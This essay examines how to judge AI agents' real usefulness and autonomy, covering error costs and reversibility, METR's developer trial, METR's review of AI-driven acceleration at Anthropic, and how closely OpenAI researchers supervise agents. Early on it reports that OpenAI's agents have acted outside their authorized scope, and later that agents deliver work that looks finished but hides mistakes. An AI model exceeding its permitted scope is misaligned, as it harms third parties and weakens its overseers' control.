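An average score can be misleading because a few errors can cost more than all the rest combined. An agent that mishandles one refund in a thousand may be cheaper than a clerk, but a single error that refunds every customer could wipe out the savings. An employer can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent is able to do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* separates who approves an action from whether anyone can undo it. If a shop holds each refund for a day before sending the money, a clerk can reverse a mistake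 that would otherwise be permanent, so the agent doesn't need to be as reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have also acted outside their authorized scope, and a score that counts only completed tasks leaves out the harm this does to other people.

If a person can catch every error, using the agent is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than the value of the time spent checking. With a success rate of 46% on a three-hour task, a researcher saves an average of 1.4 hours before checking, so a 20-minute check leaves a saving of about an hour. This explains how agents that fail at about half of such tasks can still be popular with researchers, who can inspect their work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. In a survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024,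 according to Infobae.

Checking an agent's work isn't always quick, though. TechRadar notes that agents at OpenAI can produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. An error in 2,000 lines of code may take longer to find than the code would have taken to write.

### When people misjudge the time saved

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025. The trial measured the total time developers spent on a task, including time spent instructing the AI, waiting for it and correcting its work. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

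Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old and the developers knew their projects unusually well, which left an assistant little to add. The study also measured only time, not code quality. The misjudgement is more likely to be a lasting problem. The developers were experts assessing their own work, yet they were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. A company that asks its staff how much time agents save could be misled just as badly.

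In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about AI use. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Records of output don't depend on people's memories, but they are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to conclude from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before, which would be false if agents write three lines where a person would have written one. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

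### Whether people let the agent act

Even if the score is right, the tasks and conditions match the job, and the agent is reliable, people may refuse to let it work alone. The premise that they will agree differs from the others because better results can't guarantee it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a limit of this kind in March 2026. He said that AI now did experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but that he would not let it "design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. His reason then was the limits of AI's ability. By June, he and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, were giving a different reason, writing that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating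 everything is not the future we want"* reports. Someone who holds that view would limit an agent's permissions however well it scored.

Greater ability can even lead a developer to restrict a model more. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning a dangerous level of skill at attacking computer systems. It then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the share of computing it gave to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59% in the following week. Most of that computing went to other models.

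Such limits may not last. A company that insists on approving every step will lose time to a rival that doesn't, and an employee with thirty approvals waiting will start to click through them. These pressures lead people to give an agent more permission whether or not it is reliable enough, so widespread use of unsupervised agents would be poor evidence that they can work unsupervised.

### Twice the speed with people in charge

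The best outside evidence on how an AI company uses its own agents is a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main findings at length.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, it estimates that they are now improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate as 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

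The Indian Express notes that people remained in control throughout. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and makes few contributions fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

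This is compatible with Naam's short horizons. If agents do 60% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 40% at their old speed, the whole job takes 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 2.5 times as fast. A company can therefore double its pace with agents that nobody would leave unsupervised. The same arithmetic shows why METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. An individual's gain on the tasks that AI handles well is larger than the company's gain, because the company still has to wait for the rest of the work.

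METR calculated the 1.9 figure from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, so the figure isn't independent evidence that higher scores lead to better work. The index covers tasks with checkable answers and may overstate broader improvement. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. But METR also lists ways it could be underestimating the change, including further automation of research.

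Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement from the published report. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR was free to state its conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to think it misrepresented them, but readers have to take the share it attributes to AI largely on trust.

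### How closely people supervise

In OpenAI's November report, according to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, while models helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the same researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. The lesson of the developer trial applies to these accounts because they are recollections, but they suggest that agents' role in choosing ideas is growing from a very low level.

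On Feng and colleagues' scale, a conversation about ideas is L2, where the user and the agent plan together. Much of the routine work must be closer to L4. Infobae puts the average OpenAI researcher's use at 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, or about 46 hours, which is 11 times as much as in May. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak periods. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day just watching the agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work, and less on a day with meetings or other work.

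Agents can run unsupervised for most of the day and still depend on a person to choose the task and repair the result. Hours run are a poor measure of autonomy unless the company using them also records how often people corrected the work and how many errors were found only later.
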